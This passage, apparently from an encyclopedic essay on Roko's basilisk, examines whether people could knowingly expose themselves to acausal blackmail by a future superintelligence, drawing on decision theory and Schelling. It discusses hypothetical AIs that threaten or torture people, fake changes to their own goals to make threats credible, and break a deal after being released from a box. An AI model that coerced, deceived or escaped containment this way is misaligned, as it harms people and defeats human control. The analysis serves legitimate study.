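# Whether humans can knowingly make themselves vulnerable to blackmail by a future superintelligence

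## Roko's argument and the claim that nobody could expose themselves to it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. A user named Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The punishment would be a kind of blackmail. The AI cannot send a demand back in time, but a person who works out today what it would do might still feel pressure to help build it. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because, on Roko's account, merely following the argument puts a person at risk.

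LessWrong's readers mostly rejected the argument. Their usual reply was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. In 2014 Yudkowsky gave the less obvious reply that no human knew enough to become a victim of this sort of blackmail, even deliberately. Whether he was right depends on what one agent must know about another before a threat between them can work. Decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) address this question, and Roko built his argument from puzzles in those fields.

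### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma two players meet once, with no way to make a binding agreement. Each secretly chooses to cooperate or to defect. LessWrong, in its encyclopedia entry on the basilisk, uses these payoffs:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | $10 each | first gets $0, second gets $15 |
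| **First player defects** | first gets $15, second gets $0 | $1 each |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns $15 rather than $10, and if the other defects, it earns $1 rather than nothing. So two players who both reason this way get $1 each, although they would have got $10 each by cooperating.

Suppose the second player is an exact copy of the first. The two reason identically and make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each. Cooperating seems the obvious choice, but causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, still leads to defection. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so a causal reasoner treats the other's move as a fixed unknown. If the chance that the copy cooperates is *p*, cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars and defecting is worth 15*p* + (1 − *p*),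 or 14*p* + 1. Defecting is ahead by 4*p* + 1, which is positive for every value of *p*. Both copies therefore defect and get $1 each.

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, raises the same difficulty with only one player. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are settled before the player chooses, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes, which adds $1,000 either way. Yet players who take both will nearly always leave with $1,000, while players who take only the second will nearly always leave with $1 million. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, taking only the second box brings 1,000,000*q* dollars on average and taking both brings 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*).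 Taking only the second box therefore does better on average once *q* is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

Logical decision theory is a family of theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) that handle both puzzles differently. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or someone predicts it. It cooperates with its copy because the copy runs the same procedure. It also takes one box, because an accurate prediction amounts to an earlier run of that procedure. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes the decision process as a logical cause of both the player's choice and the prediction, though the choice causes nothing in the past.

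Yudkowsky proposed the timeless version. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed the updateless one, in which an agent chooses a policy (a rule for what to do on each possible observation) rather than a single act. According to LessWrong, though, causal decision theory is the most popular theory among working decision theorists, and nobody has fully formalised the updateless alternative. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, complains that popular articles on the basilisk leave readers unaware that academics disagree about problems like Newcomb's.

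Two players need not be exact copies for this to work. Suppose the other player makes the same move with probability *q*, whichever move that is, because it runs much the same procedure. Cooperating is then worth 10*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 15(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 62.5%. But a player needs some reason to believe that the other is that similar. Under timeless decision theory, two players cooperate provided that both run it and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. This condition is hard for strangers to meet, and it matters a great deal for Roko's argument.

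### Alice and Bob

Roko noticed that an agent who can cooperate across time can apparently also make threats across time. LessWrong explains the idea with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will live later. Bob is a program that produces things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has Bob's complete source code and is certain that he will exist.

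Bob has not sent Alice anything and could not have. She reads the code, sees what he will do in each case, and seems to have a good reason to pay. The threat depends entirely on what she knows, because Bob's future behaviour would have given her no reason to do anything if she had never seen the code.

This is an acausal threat, meaning a threat that nobody sends. Instead, the target works out what the threatener would do, and the threatener works out how the target would respond. The threat depends on follow-through, which means the threatener carries out the punishment if the target does not comply. Whether Bob would follow through depends on how he makes decisions.

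If Bob is a causal reasoner, he will not punish Alice for refusing to pay. By the time he exists, she has either paid or not, so punishing her would waste resources. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. Suppose instead that Bob follows a logical decision theory. Alice models him accurately, so she is in effect running a copy of him in her head. Bob's decision whether to punish people who do not pay also determines what that copy will do, and therefore what Alice expects. This is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy again, except that the two parties no longer want the same thing.

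Roko's version replaced Bob with a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) and Alice with people who knew about existential risks, such as human extinction, and had money to give. He assumed that the AI's builders would have given it a benevolent goal that Yudkowsky had sketched, "coherent extrapolated volition", which meant roughly doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. An AI with that goal would want to exist as early as possible, because it could do so much good. Roko suggested that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about the risks and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would target people who had considered this argument, since they had a better chance of simulating its source code in their heads. He granted that this would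 be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit that sort of injustice for the greater good.

Alice knows much more about Bob than Roko's donors knew about any future superintelligence. She has Bob's code and knows that he is coming, while the donors had only a rough description of a goal that somebody might someday give to a machine.

Many later accounts also get Roko's conclusion backwards. RationalWiki, which covered the episode while LessWrong's users could not discuss it, introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, an argument for giving money to AI projects out of fear. Bensinger points out that Roko was instead arguing that nobody should build an AI with this goal, because it would blackmail people, which Roko considered intolerable. When another commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko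 answered "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and proposed giving AI a goal that ruled out threats against people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger traces the mistake to confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". Roko asserted the conditional and used it as a reason to avoid P. Bensinger adds that the sites repeating the story never cite anyone who used the argument to ask for money.

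### Why punish anyone afterwards?

LessWrong's readers objected in 2010, as most people would, that once the AI exists, punishing people who did not help build it would use up resources without making it arrive any earlier. The AI would therefore not punish them, and anyone who could foresee this would have nothing to fear. Under causal decision theory, the AI has no reason to carry out the threat, because nothing it does can change the past.

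Yudkowsky accepted in 2014 that this objection to Roko is less conclusive than it looks, because the same reasoning also rules out cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs a player $5 if the other has cooperated and $1 if the other has defected, and it cannot change the other's move. Anyone who thinks the copies should cooperate anyway has stopped believing that a sacrifice is worth making only if it causes something good, which is the belief that made the objection seem decisive. As Yudkowsky put it, most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly challenges to the first obvious reason why the basilisk would fail. Similarly, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise after it becomes inconvenient can presumably bind itself to carry out a threat.

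A logical decision theory might lead agents to cooperate with their copies and still lead them to ignore threats, so it doesn't follow that such theories make blackmail work. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory leads agents to give in to blackmail, or under what conditions one would, and a theory that did so would be a poor candidate for the correct one. The objection is therefore in doubt but not refuted.

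Tailcalled, a LessWrong user quoted in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, tries to rescue the claim that nobody could expose themselves. The argument starts from an AI that reasons causally and asks whether it would turn itself into an agent that makes acausal deals. It might, because others would then have reason to deal with it. But the causal benefits of the change all lie in the future, so the AI would only have a reason to honour deals that begin after the change, and whatever people did about AI in 2010 came long before that. The post replies that this holds only if the AI counts benefits causally, and that an agent which already reasoned logically would count others as well. Both points seem right, so Tailcalled's argument gives a reason to dismiss the basilisk only if a future superintelligence would start out reasoning causally, and nobody knows which decision theory it would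 start with.

### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2014

In a Reddit comment, Yudkowsky wrote that for the basilisk to "work", a person would have to think a thought that actually gave future superintelligences an incentive to hurt them. He explained why the objection about wasted resources was open to challenge. He then said that, as he understood the situation at the time, there was "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge needed" to set themselves up for blackmail, even if they were deliberately trying to.

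This is the infeasibility claim. It rules out self-exposure, which here means knowingly giving a threatener a reason to follow through. He argued mainly that an AI would rather bluff, letting people believe in the threat without intending to carry it out, and that no human knows enough about such an AI to be sure it isn't bluffing. He said there were further obstacles, but he chose not to discuss them in case somebody found a way around the first one, so he never published his full case.

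Later summaries tend to lose the careful wording of the infeasibility claim. The claim is about knowledge and leaves open whether anyone would be willing to expose themselves. It describes the situation in 2014, so it could have been true then even if later discoveries make it false. Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was having terrible nightmares about punishment by a future AI. That person plainly believed in the threat, which is consistent with the claim, because the claim denies that such a belief gave any future AI a reason to carry the threat out.

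Yudkowsky had held a less definite version of this view from the start. In an angry reply to Roko in 2010, he warned readers not to think in detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail them, because only that could give such a machine a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and added, "I'm not sure I know the sufficient detail." He then deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years. He later explained that he had feared some unknown variant of the idea might work. The ban made the basilisk famous. *Slate* ran an article on it in July 2014, and the webcomic xkcd joked about it that November.

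The 2014 comment is harder to date exactly, and only the year is certain. LessWrong quotes it at length and places it in a Reddit thread from that year, but Yudkowsky wrote about the basilisk in at least two such threads. One was an r/Futurology thread about the basilisk, where Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, dates a comment of his to 4 August. The other was on r/xkcd in November, where moderators removed his reply and later restored an edited version. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the LessWrong thread about the comic, a commenter quotes the crucial sentence as coming from "one of Eliezer's replies". The August thread is the more likely source, since the passage seems to answer the general question of what the truth about the basilisk is.

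*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes an apparent consensus on LessWrong by 2026 that acausal extortion does not work on humans, but calls the reasons for it inconclusive. These reasons vary, so people who agree that the basilisk is harmless may be relying on different beliefs, several of which sound like the infeasibility claim but are independent of it.

The claim that nobody could expose themselves to blackmail by a future AI is different from the claim that no such AI will ever exist. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes would never torture people for failing to help it. But he considered Roko's choice of AI a distraction, and he worried about the whole class of similar scenarios, including ones with AIs that are not benevolent at all. The infeasibility claim applies to those too, and it would hold even if a superintelligence inclined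 to blackmail were certain to arrive, just as Bob is, so long as nobody alive today could take Alice's position.

Others dismiss the basilisk because they think acausal reasoning is a mistake. If they are right, nobody can expose themselves to it, however much they know. Yudkowsky could hardly argue this, since he invented one of the theories that use such reasoning. In the same comment, he allowed that two AIs might manage to cooperate this way if they knew enough about each other and were both eager to cooperate. David Auerbach wrote in the *Slate* article that the basilisk threatened only people who had accepted Yudkowsky's kind of decision theory. The infeasibility claim contradicts this, since Yudkowsky had accepted that kind of theory and still counted himself among the people who could not be blackmailed. A commenter in *xkcd on the AI box experiment* complained, with some justification,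 that readers thought Yudkowsky had denied the basilisk altogether when he had denied only the version that was causing trouble.

Yudkowsky also held that people should refuse all blackmail as a matter of policy. In 2010 he wrote that the obvious course was to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and to ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. But people can ignore this advice, and the infeasibility claim is about someone who does. This person would willingly give in to blackmail and looks for a way to make a future AI's threat against them worth carrying out. In 2014 Yudkowsky thought that they would fail for lack of knowledge.

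## Three ways to respond to a threat, and which of them gives a reason to carry it out

The target of a threat can be harmed by complying and losing what was demanded, or by refusing and being punished. Anyone who gave away their savings because Roko's argument frightened them would have lost the money, even if no AI ever had a reason to punish them. The infeasibility claim is only about the punishment, not about whether people can frighten themselves into complying.

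The threatener needs a reason because punishing someone normally leaves the punisher worse off. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on making AI safe), includes this in its definition of extortion. The extorter can leave things as they are or make a threat. If threatened, the victim can surrender or resist, and if the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or drop it. The extorter does best if the victim surrenders, but does worse by carrying out the threat than by dropping it.

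The economist Schelling (1980) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, why people make such threats anyway. He argues that the threatener wants compliance and, if the threat secures it, does not have to carry the threat out. A threatener may therefore gain by binding itself in advance to a punishment it would not want to inflict when the time came. It may gain just as much by bluffing, if the target believes the bluff.

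Whether a bluff can get the target to comply depends on how the target decides. A refuser never complies. A credulous payer complies if they believe the threat, whether or not the threatener would carry it out. A responsive payer complies if and only if the threatener would carry it out.

### What each response is worth to the threatener

Suppose, for illustration, that compliance is worth 100 to the threatener and punishing costs it 10. Suppose also that payers sometimes lose their nerve or run out of money, so they pay only 60% of the time even when they have their usual reason to pay. The threatener knows which kind of target it faces and decides in advance whether to bluff or follow through.

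| Target | Average gain from bluffing | Average gain from following through |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous payer (pays 60% of the time either way) | 60 | 56 |
| Refuser (never pays) | 0 | −10 |
| Responsive payer (pays 60% of the time against real threats, never against bluffs) | 0 | 56 |

Only the responsive payer gives a threatener a reason to follow through. Against the credulous payer, a bluffer collects 100 in 60% of cases, for an average of 60. A threatener that follows through collects the same amount but spends 10 on punishment in the other 40% of cases, which lowers its average to 56. Against the refuser, a bluffer gets nothing, and a threatener that follows through loses 10 every time. The responsive payer never pays a bluffer, so the threatener averages 56 by following through and gets nothing by bluffing.

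The targets differ in sensitivity, which is how much more likely a target is to comply if the threatener would follow through than if it would bluff. Sensitivity is 60 percentage points for the responsive payer and zero for the refuser and the credulous payer. Self-exposure therefore means knowingly becoming a responsive payer. Fear and willingness to comply are not enough, because a credulous payer may be terrified and hand over everything, and the threatener still does better by not punishing anyone.

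Even a responsive payer is punished only after failing to pay. One who always paid when the threat was real would bring the threatener 100 and never be punished. Schelling likewise argues that, in general, the more certain a threatener is to punish refusal, the less likely it is to have to.

The table shows what a threatener gains once the target has settled on a policy, but not which policy a sensible target would choose. This limit matters when each side can predict the other. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats might lead to suffering on a large scale, considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or it might commit itself to punishing refusal, and the target might foresee that and give in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this simple case.

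A 1958 robbery in New York illustrates how a credulous payer decides. A woman passed a bank teller a note claiming that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and gave her $3,420. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used the case in a 1959 lecture on threats. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Casselman works through the teller's choice with made-up numbers. The teller loses 20 if he complies. If he resists, he loses 100 if the woman punishes him and nothing if she does not. His average loss from resisting is therefore 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, so he should comply when *p* is above 20%. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

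The teller could not test the liquid. If the glass had held water, he would have seen the same glass and note and made the same estimate of *p*, so the woman had nothing to gain by bringing real acid. Suppose he could tell whether she had acid and would throw it, and he paid only if both were true. She would then have had a reason to bring acid and be ready to throw it. So the same person can be a credulous payer towards one threatener and a responsive payer towards another, depending on what that person can find out about each.

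Threateners have ways of influencing the estimate. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of his lecture, lists four:

- binding oneself irrevocably
- putting up a forfeit
- making the victim unsure what would be rational
- appearing irrational, or being so

Threateners change what they will actually do when they bind themselves to carry out a threat, or put up something they will forfeit if they don't. Confusing the victim or pretending to be mad may change only what the victim expects, which is enough to make a credulous victim give in.

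*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes the same temptation in an AI that can rewrite its own goals. Such an AI could give itself a strong desire to keep its word, so that others would believe its threats. But acting on the new goals would sometimes set back its old ones, so convincingly faking the change would serve the old goals better still. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. A responsive payer would need such evidence.

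The table omits reputation, an ordinary reason to carry out a threat. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible, though it can also lose the threatener future trade. A threatener that expected many more victims might therefore punish even someone who refused, as an example to the rest. Reputation matters less for a superintelligence far more powerful than everything around it, because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it need not worry about how others treat it. A superintelligence that expected to meet rivals might care about its reputation, but its reason to punish would then come from those rivals, not from anything its human victim knew about it.

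Refusers also depend on the threatener recognising that they will not pay. Miller and colleagues think blackmailers would probably leave an AI alone if they believed it would never pay. Schelling adds that both sides lose if the target's obstinacy fails to convince the threatener and the threatener commits itself anyway. With the numbers above, a threatener that had to treat all its targets alike would gain by following through if there were one responsive payer for every five refusers, since it would earn 56 from the payer and lose 50 on the refusers. A superintelligence that could predict each person separately would not need to treat them alike.

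### People who make themselves blackmailable on purpose

People sometimes make themselves open to blackmail deliberately, because otherwise nobody would trust them. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both men know he would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something he could be blackmailed for or, if he has never done such a thing, do one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because he can expose the prisoner if the prisoner talks.

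The prisoner has become a responsive payer. He stays silent instead of going to the police only because the kidnapper could retaliate, and probably would, since once caught he would have little to lose by talking. The prisoner has accepted a lasting vulnerability to get out alive.

Such a bargain can leave the weaker party worse off than necessary. In John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", which Schelling cites, a man who accidentally overhears a murder is forced at gunpoint to leave fingerprints and other evidence, so that the police will charge him if they find the body. Schelling thinks the man should have insisted on evidence that made him share the guilt with the real murderer. As things stood, the murderer could let him take the blame even if he kept quiet. Miller and colleagues state the general requirement that the victim should believe the harm will follow if, and only if, they do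 not comply. The threatener therefore needs a reason to spare people who comply as well as a reason to punish people who don't.

Rulers once exchanged hostages for much the same purpose. A king who sent his daughter to live at an enemy's court gave the enemy someone to harm if he broke an agreement, which made his word more believable. But the enemy had to believe that he cared about her, and Schelling remarked that the king might be unable to dispel the suspicion that he disliked the girl. Schelling also imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia as a guarantee against an American nuclear attack, and admitted that Americans could not be quite sure even this would convince the Russians.

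Business relies on a milder version of the same arrangement. Schelling describes a corporation's legal right to be sued as the power to make a promise, since lenders can deal with a company they can take to court. He also regards the American troops in Europe, and perhaps even more their wives and children, as hostages showing that America could not stay out of a European war. That case differs from the kidnapping because America exposed its own people to make its own threat to fight more believable.

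The prisoner can do all this because the kidnapper is in the room and can say what he wants. The kidnapper also holds the damaging information, and the prisoner can see why he would use it. A future superintelligence compares poorly on most of these points:

| What the prisoner relies on | The kidnapper | A future superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener exists when the target decides | Yes | No, and it may never exist |
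| The threatener can communicate its demand and its commitment | Yes | No |
| The threatener holds the means of punishment | Yes, since he knows of the act | Not yet, though it might later |
| The target can see the threatener's reasons to follow through | Yes, from ordinary human motives | No, unless the target can work them out from its design |

An acausal threat might be possible despite the first of these gaps and even without communication, as Bob's threat to Alice was, because she had his code. Someone dealing with a future superintelligence has to predict its reasons without meeting it or reading its code, so their understanding of those reasons has to replace everything the prisoner learns from being in the same room as the kidnapper.

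It is hard for people to tell whether a future superintelligence would carry out its threats. Schelling recommends that a threatener break a large threat into a series of small ones, so that it can carry out the first few and show that it means the rest. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that this is impossible when the threatener can act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. It adds that an advanced AI might predict human behaviour perfectly while remaining opaque to humans. Such an AI could tell a responsive payer from a credulous one, but a person cannot be a responsive payer towards an AI whose bluffs look just like its real threats.

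### Being out of reach of a threat

If blackmail requires the threatener to reach its target, people who cannot receive threats ought to be safe from them. Schelling gives the example of a racketeer, who cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. He also gives the example of voters who have to vote in secret. Threatening them is useless because they cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can punish them based on their vote.

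His most vivid example comes from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner whom he intends to execute but has no reason to torture. The prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother's life. Angelo finds her attractive and proposes a dishonourable bargain, and when she declines, he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. By coming to help her brother, she gives Angelo someone to threaten, and therefore a reason to threaten torture.

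Staying out of reach works only if the target does it before the threatener commits to the threat. Schelling notes that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good once the sender has committed. The threatener also has to know that the message cannot get through, or it may make the threat anyway and then have to carry it out. Schelling thinks soldiers facing a hostile crowd should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, so that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through.

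Someone who only imagines a threat is harder to classify, because they have received no message but may still act as if they had. Suppose Angelo's prisoner has a sister who stays at home and guesses what Angelo would demand if she came to him. If Angelo does not know she exists, her guess gives him no reason to torture anyone. If he does know about her, and expects her to give in because of what she has imagined, he can wait for her to arrive. She is then a credulous payer who would imagine the same thing whether he meant it or not, so he still has no reason to be ready to torture her brother.

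Angelo would have a reason to mean his threat only if he knew that the sister's picture of him depended on what he really intended, so that she would stay at home if he were bluffing. It is hard to see how she could form such a picture by imagination alone. She would need evidence, such as a reliable account of how he had treated other prisoners and their families.

The same is true of a person lying awake over a future superintelligence. Their fear is real and may lead them to give money away, but an AI that would bluff and an AI that would follow through could both inspire it. Schelling insists that to communicate a threat, the threatener has to provide evidence of its commitment as well as words. He points out that a person can send a signed cheque by post but cannot show over the telephone that a cheque's signature is genuine. Someone can likewise imagine every word of an AI's threat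 and still have no evidence that the AI would carry it out. Bob's source code was such evidence, because it would have been different if Bob were an agent that bluffs.

Schelling also discusses a witness in custody who cannot receive instructions about what to say. Schelling argues that nobody can intimidate this witness into giving false testimony, because although he might infer that he would be punished for not giving it, he does not know what the people who would punish him want him to say. Roko's post did tell its readers what to do, which was to give all their disposable income to reducing existential risk, but Roko was guessing at what a machine that did not exist would want. His readers could follow the demand without learning whether a real AI would punish them for ignoring it.

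The secrecy that protects voters in a secret ballot would probably be less useful here, because a future superintelligence might be able to learn from old bank records who had given money and punish people accordingly. A person who wanted to be safe from its threats would have to rely on their own ignorance of what it would do. Schelling thinks genuine ignorance may be better than feigned ignorance because it is more likely to convince the threatener. An AI that could predict people well would be hard to fool by feigning ignorance.

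Yudkowsky's 2010 warning against thinking about blackmailers in detail resembles Schelling's advice to be unavailable when a threat might arrive. A kidnap victim's family can refuse to answer the telephone, but an acausal threat reaches its target only through the target's own reasoning, so the equivalent precaution is to leave that reasoning unfinished. Someone who wanted to be blackmailed would have to complete the reasoning correctly.

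## The argument that no human has the knowledge required

Yudkowsky argued for the infeasibility claim in a few paragraphs of his 2014 comment and left readers to fill in some of the steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A blackmailing AI would rather bluff than pay for punishment.
2. It has a reason to follow through only if the target's compliance depends on whether it would.
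3. Compliance can depend on this only if the target can tell a real threat from a bluff.
4. Telling them apart requires detailed knowledge of the AI.
5. No human has that knowledge.

If all five are true, no human can be a responsive payer towards a future superintelligence, so nobody can expose themselves to one.

Yudkowsky states premises 1 and 5 outright. He covers premises 3 and 4 together when he writes that a player in the prisoner's dilemma needs "very strong knowledge" of the other player to be confident that it won't quietly defect. Premise 2 is only implicit in his comment, but the AI researcher Nate Soares states it explicitly in a 2022 essay on whether humans could trade with a hostile AI. Yudkowsky helped edit that essay and wrote a few of its paragraphs, so it is probably close to his view.

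The boldest version of premise 4 comes from a LessWrong moderator who writes as Raemon. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) reprints Yudkowsky's comment for readers who are frightened of the basilisk. Raemon adds that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI means simulating it in high resolution, and that "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." He says such a simulation takes an enormous brain, and he would want one at least the size of a planet before he tried it.

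### Why the AI would rather bluff

Bluffing usually takes some effort. The woman who robbed the New York bank, for example, had to write a note and fill a glass. An AI behind an acausal threat has nothing to prepare, because its targets have already imagined the threat. Once it exists, it can bluff by not carrying the threat out.

Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where the best result for a player is to convince the other that both will cooperate and then defect. The AI cooperates by punishing people who refuse, and defects by not bothering. But with the payoffs that LessWrong uses, a player gains $5 by betraying a partner who cooperates, while an AI gains nothing by bluffing someone who gives in. If punishing someone lowers the AI's payoff by 10, as before, bluffing a person who gives in 99% of the time raises it by only 0.1 on average. This difference doesn't help the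 basilisk argument much, because hardly anyone seems to have given in, so an AI that followed through would have a great many people to punish.

Premise 1 is false for an AI that enjoys hurting people. But such an AI would also want to hurt people who gave in to its demands, so giving in would not protect anyone, and the AI could not use harm as a threat.

Premise 1 also gives the argument little support if punishment takes very few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a discussion of whether a powerful AI would spare humanity, one commenter argues that when so few resources are at stake, even tiny preferences for or against human survival will outweigh them. Blackmail is similar, since punishing one person might take a minute fraction of a superintelligence's resources. A slight dislike of cruelty would then be a better reason to spare people than saving resources, and the AI's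 slight attachment to keeping its word could be reason enough to punish them. Neither preference would come from anything the target knew, so neither would let people make themselves vulnerable. But they do mean that an AI's preference for bluffing may be weak enough to overcome easily.

### How much sensitivity a threat needs

Under premise 2, compliance must depend on whether the AI would follow through, but the premise doesn't specify how much. Neither Yudkowsky nor the later restatements work this out, so the derivation below is not theirs.

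Let *G* be what the AI gains if the target complies, and *c* what it costs to punish a refusal. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the target complies if the AI would follow through, and *p*₀ the chance if it would bluff. An AI that follows through gains *G* with probability *p*₁ and pays *c* the rest of the time, so on average it gets *p*₁*G* − (1 − *p*₁)*c*. An AI that bluffs gets *p*₀*G*. Following through is therefore better when

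(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *G* > (1 − *p*₁) × *c*

The left side is the sensitivity multiplied by the gain, and the right side is the average amount of resources the AI will use on punishment. If the sensitivity is zero, the left side is zero too, and the AI bluffs whenever punishment uses any resources and the target might refuse. If the sensitivity is above zero, whether the AI bluffs depends on how large *G* is compared with *c*.

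Suppose *G* is 1,000,000 and *c* is 1. The target complies with probability 0.010000 if the AI would bluff and 0.010001 if it would follow through, so they rarely comply and what the AI would do makes almost no difference to them. But that difference of one in a million is worth 1 to the AI on average, which is more than the expected cost of punishment, 0.989999. The AI therefore gains slightly more than 10,000.01 on average by following through, compared with 10,000 by bluffing.

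The table gives the sensitivity an AI would need for other values of *G*, again assuming the target has a 1% chance of paying a bluffer.

| Gain from compliance, as a multiple of the cost of punishment | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 trillion | about 1 in 1 trillion |

The infeasibility claim requires human sensitivity to be below a threshold that might be very small, so showing that people know very little about a future superintelligence is not enough.

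Nobody knows how large *G* would be. Soares puts a star system at roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. If an AI wants all of those resources, and one person's savings raise its chance of existing by one in a trillion, those savings are worth a trillion star systems to it. Even if it used up a whole star system to punish a refusal, it would need a sensitivity of only about one in a trillion. But if the AI would have come to exist just as soon without the money, *G* is zero and no amount of sensitivity would be enough. *G* is also zero for an AI that reasons causally, as it was for the causal version of Bob.

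The AI also doesn't have to be sure what kind of person it is dealing with. If it thinks someone has a one-in-a-million chance of being a perfectly responsive payer and would otherwise ignore it, it can treat their sensitivity as one in a million.

In the comments on Raemon's post, a reader came close to this point by asking why the target needs strong knowledge of the AI at all. The reader asked whether the AI could reason that torture "slightly increases the probability that you will cooperate" and decide that even a slight increase justified it. The reader is right that a slight increase could be enough, and Yudkowsky's comment does not address this. But the question assumes that torture would produce an increase, and for someone who gives in out of credulity, the increase is exactly zero.

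The increase could also be negative. Someone who picks up a faint sign that a certain kind of AI would really torture people might give it money, or might try to stop anyone from building it, as Roko wanted to do. If the second reaction is more common, an AI that would follow through gets less help than one that would bluff. When the question is whether the sensitivity is above one in a million, it is hard to be confident even that it is above zero.

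### Soares's argument about trade

Soares wrote his 2022 essay against a hopeful idea. Some people thought that an AI following a logical decision theory might leave humanity a share of the universe out of a general spirit of cooperation. He replies that such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, they defect, since the rock will do the same thing whatever they do. (He allows an exception for an agent that expects to meet mostly opponents who would hold its treatment of the rock against it.)

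He then imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and a person who has it locked in a box. The person would like to release it in return for half of the universe. They look at its code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a "50% chance" that it will keep its side of the bargain. They let it out because the deal is worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than they could expect from the next AI somebody builds.

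According to Soares, this person gets nothing, because they can't tell an AI that would keep the bargain from many that would break it, and they would have released any of these AIs on the same reasoning. Suppose the person releases the AI with probability *r*₁ if it would keep the bargain and *r*₀ if it would break it. Keeping the bargain gives the AI half of the universe with probability *r*₁, and breaking it gives the AI all of the universe with probability *r*₀, so the AI has a reason to keep the bargain only if *r*₁ is more than twice *r*₀. If the person releases it on a guess, the two probabilities are equal, and the AI makes twice as many paperclips by breaking the bargain.

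Even a good guess doesn't help. People might be fairly good at picking out friendly AIs from a large sample of designs, and Soares expects they would do better than chance. But that general ability doesn't tell a particular AI, when it decides whether to keep its word, whether this person would have kept it locked up if it were going to cheat.

The same reasoning applies to threats, with payment in place of release and punishment in place of the AI's half of the bargain:

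| | Trade | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does first | Releases the AI | Gives money to help build it |
| What the AI might do later at a cost to itself | Hands over half of the universe | Punishes the person for refusing |
| What would be cheaper for the AI | Keeping everything | Leaving the person alone |
| When the AI has to bear the cost | After the person does what it wants | After the person does not |

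Someone who pays because they think there is a 50% chance that an AI would punish them is a credulous payer, in the same position as the person who opens the box.

The difference in the bottom row of the table matters, though. In the trade, the AI gives up half of what it wants whenever the deal goes through, so the person must be at least twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. With a threat, the AI gives up nothing if it succeeds and possibly very little if it fails. In the example with a gain of 1,000,000, the target was only 1.0001 times as likely to give in if the AI would follow through as if it would not. Soares's argument shows convincingly that a guess is worthless to the person making it, but it does not show that threats need as much sensitivity as a trade for half of the universe, and they need far less.

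### Telling a real threat from a bluff

The AI's incentive depends on the target's sensitivity rather than the confidence Yudkowsky writes about, since someone who pays because they believe every threat can be completely confident without being sensitive at all. A very doubtful person who pays 1% of the time could still be sensitive enough to give the AI an incentive. So premise 3 is true only if "tell a real threat from a bluff" means doing very slightly better than chance. *Acausal Trade*, a LessWrong reference page, makes a similar allowance when it describes each agent as knowing "probabilistically" what the other will do.

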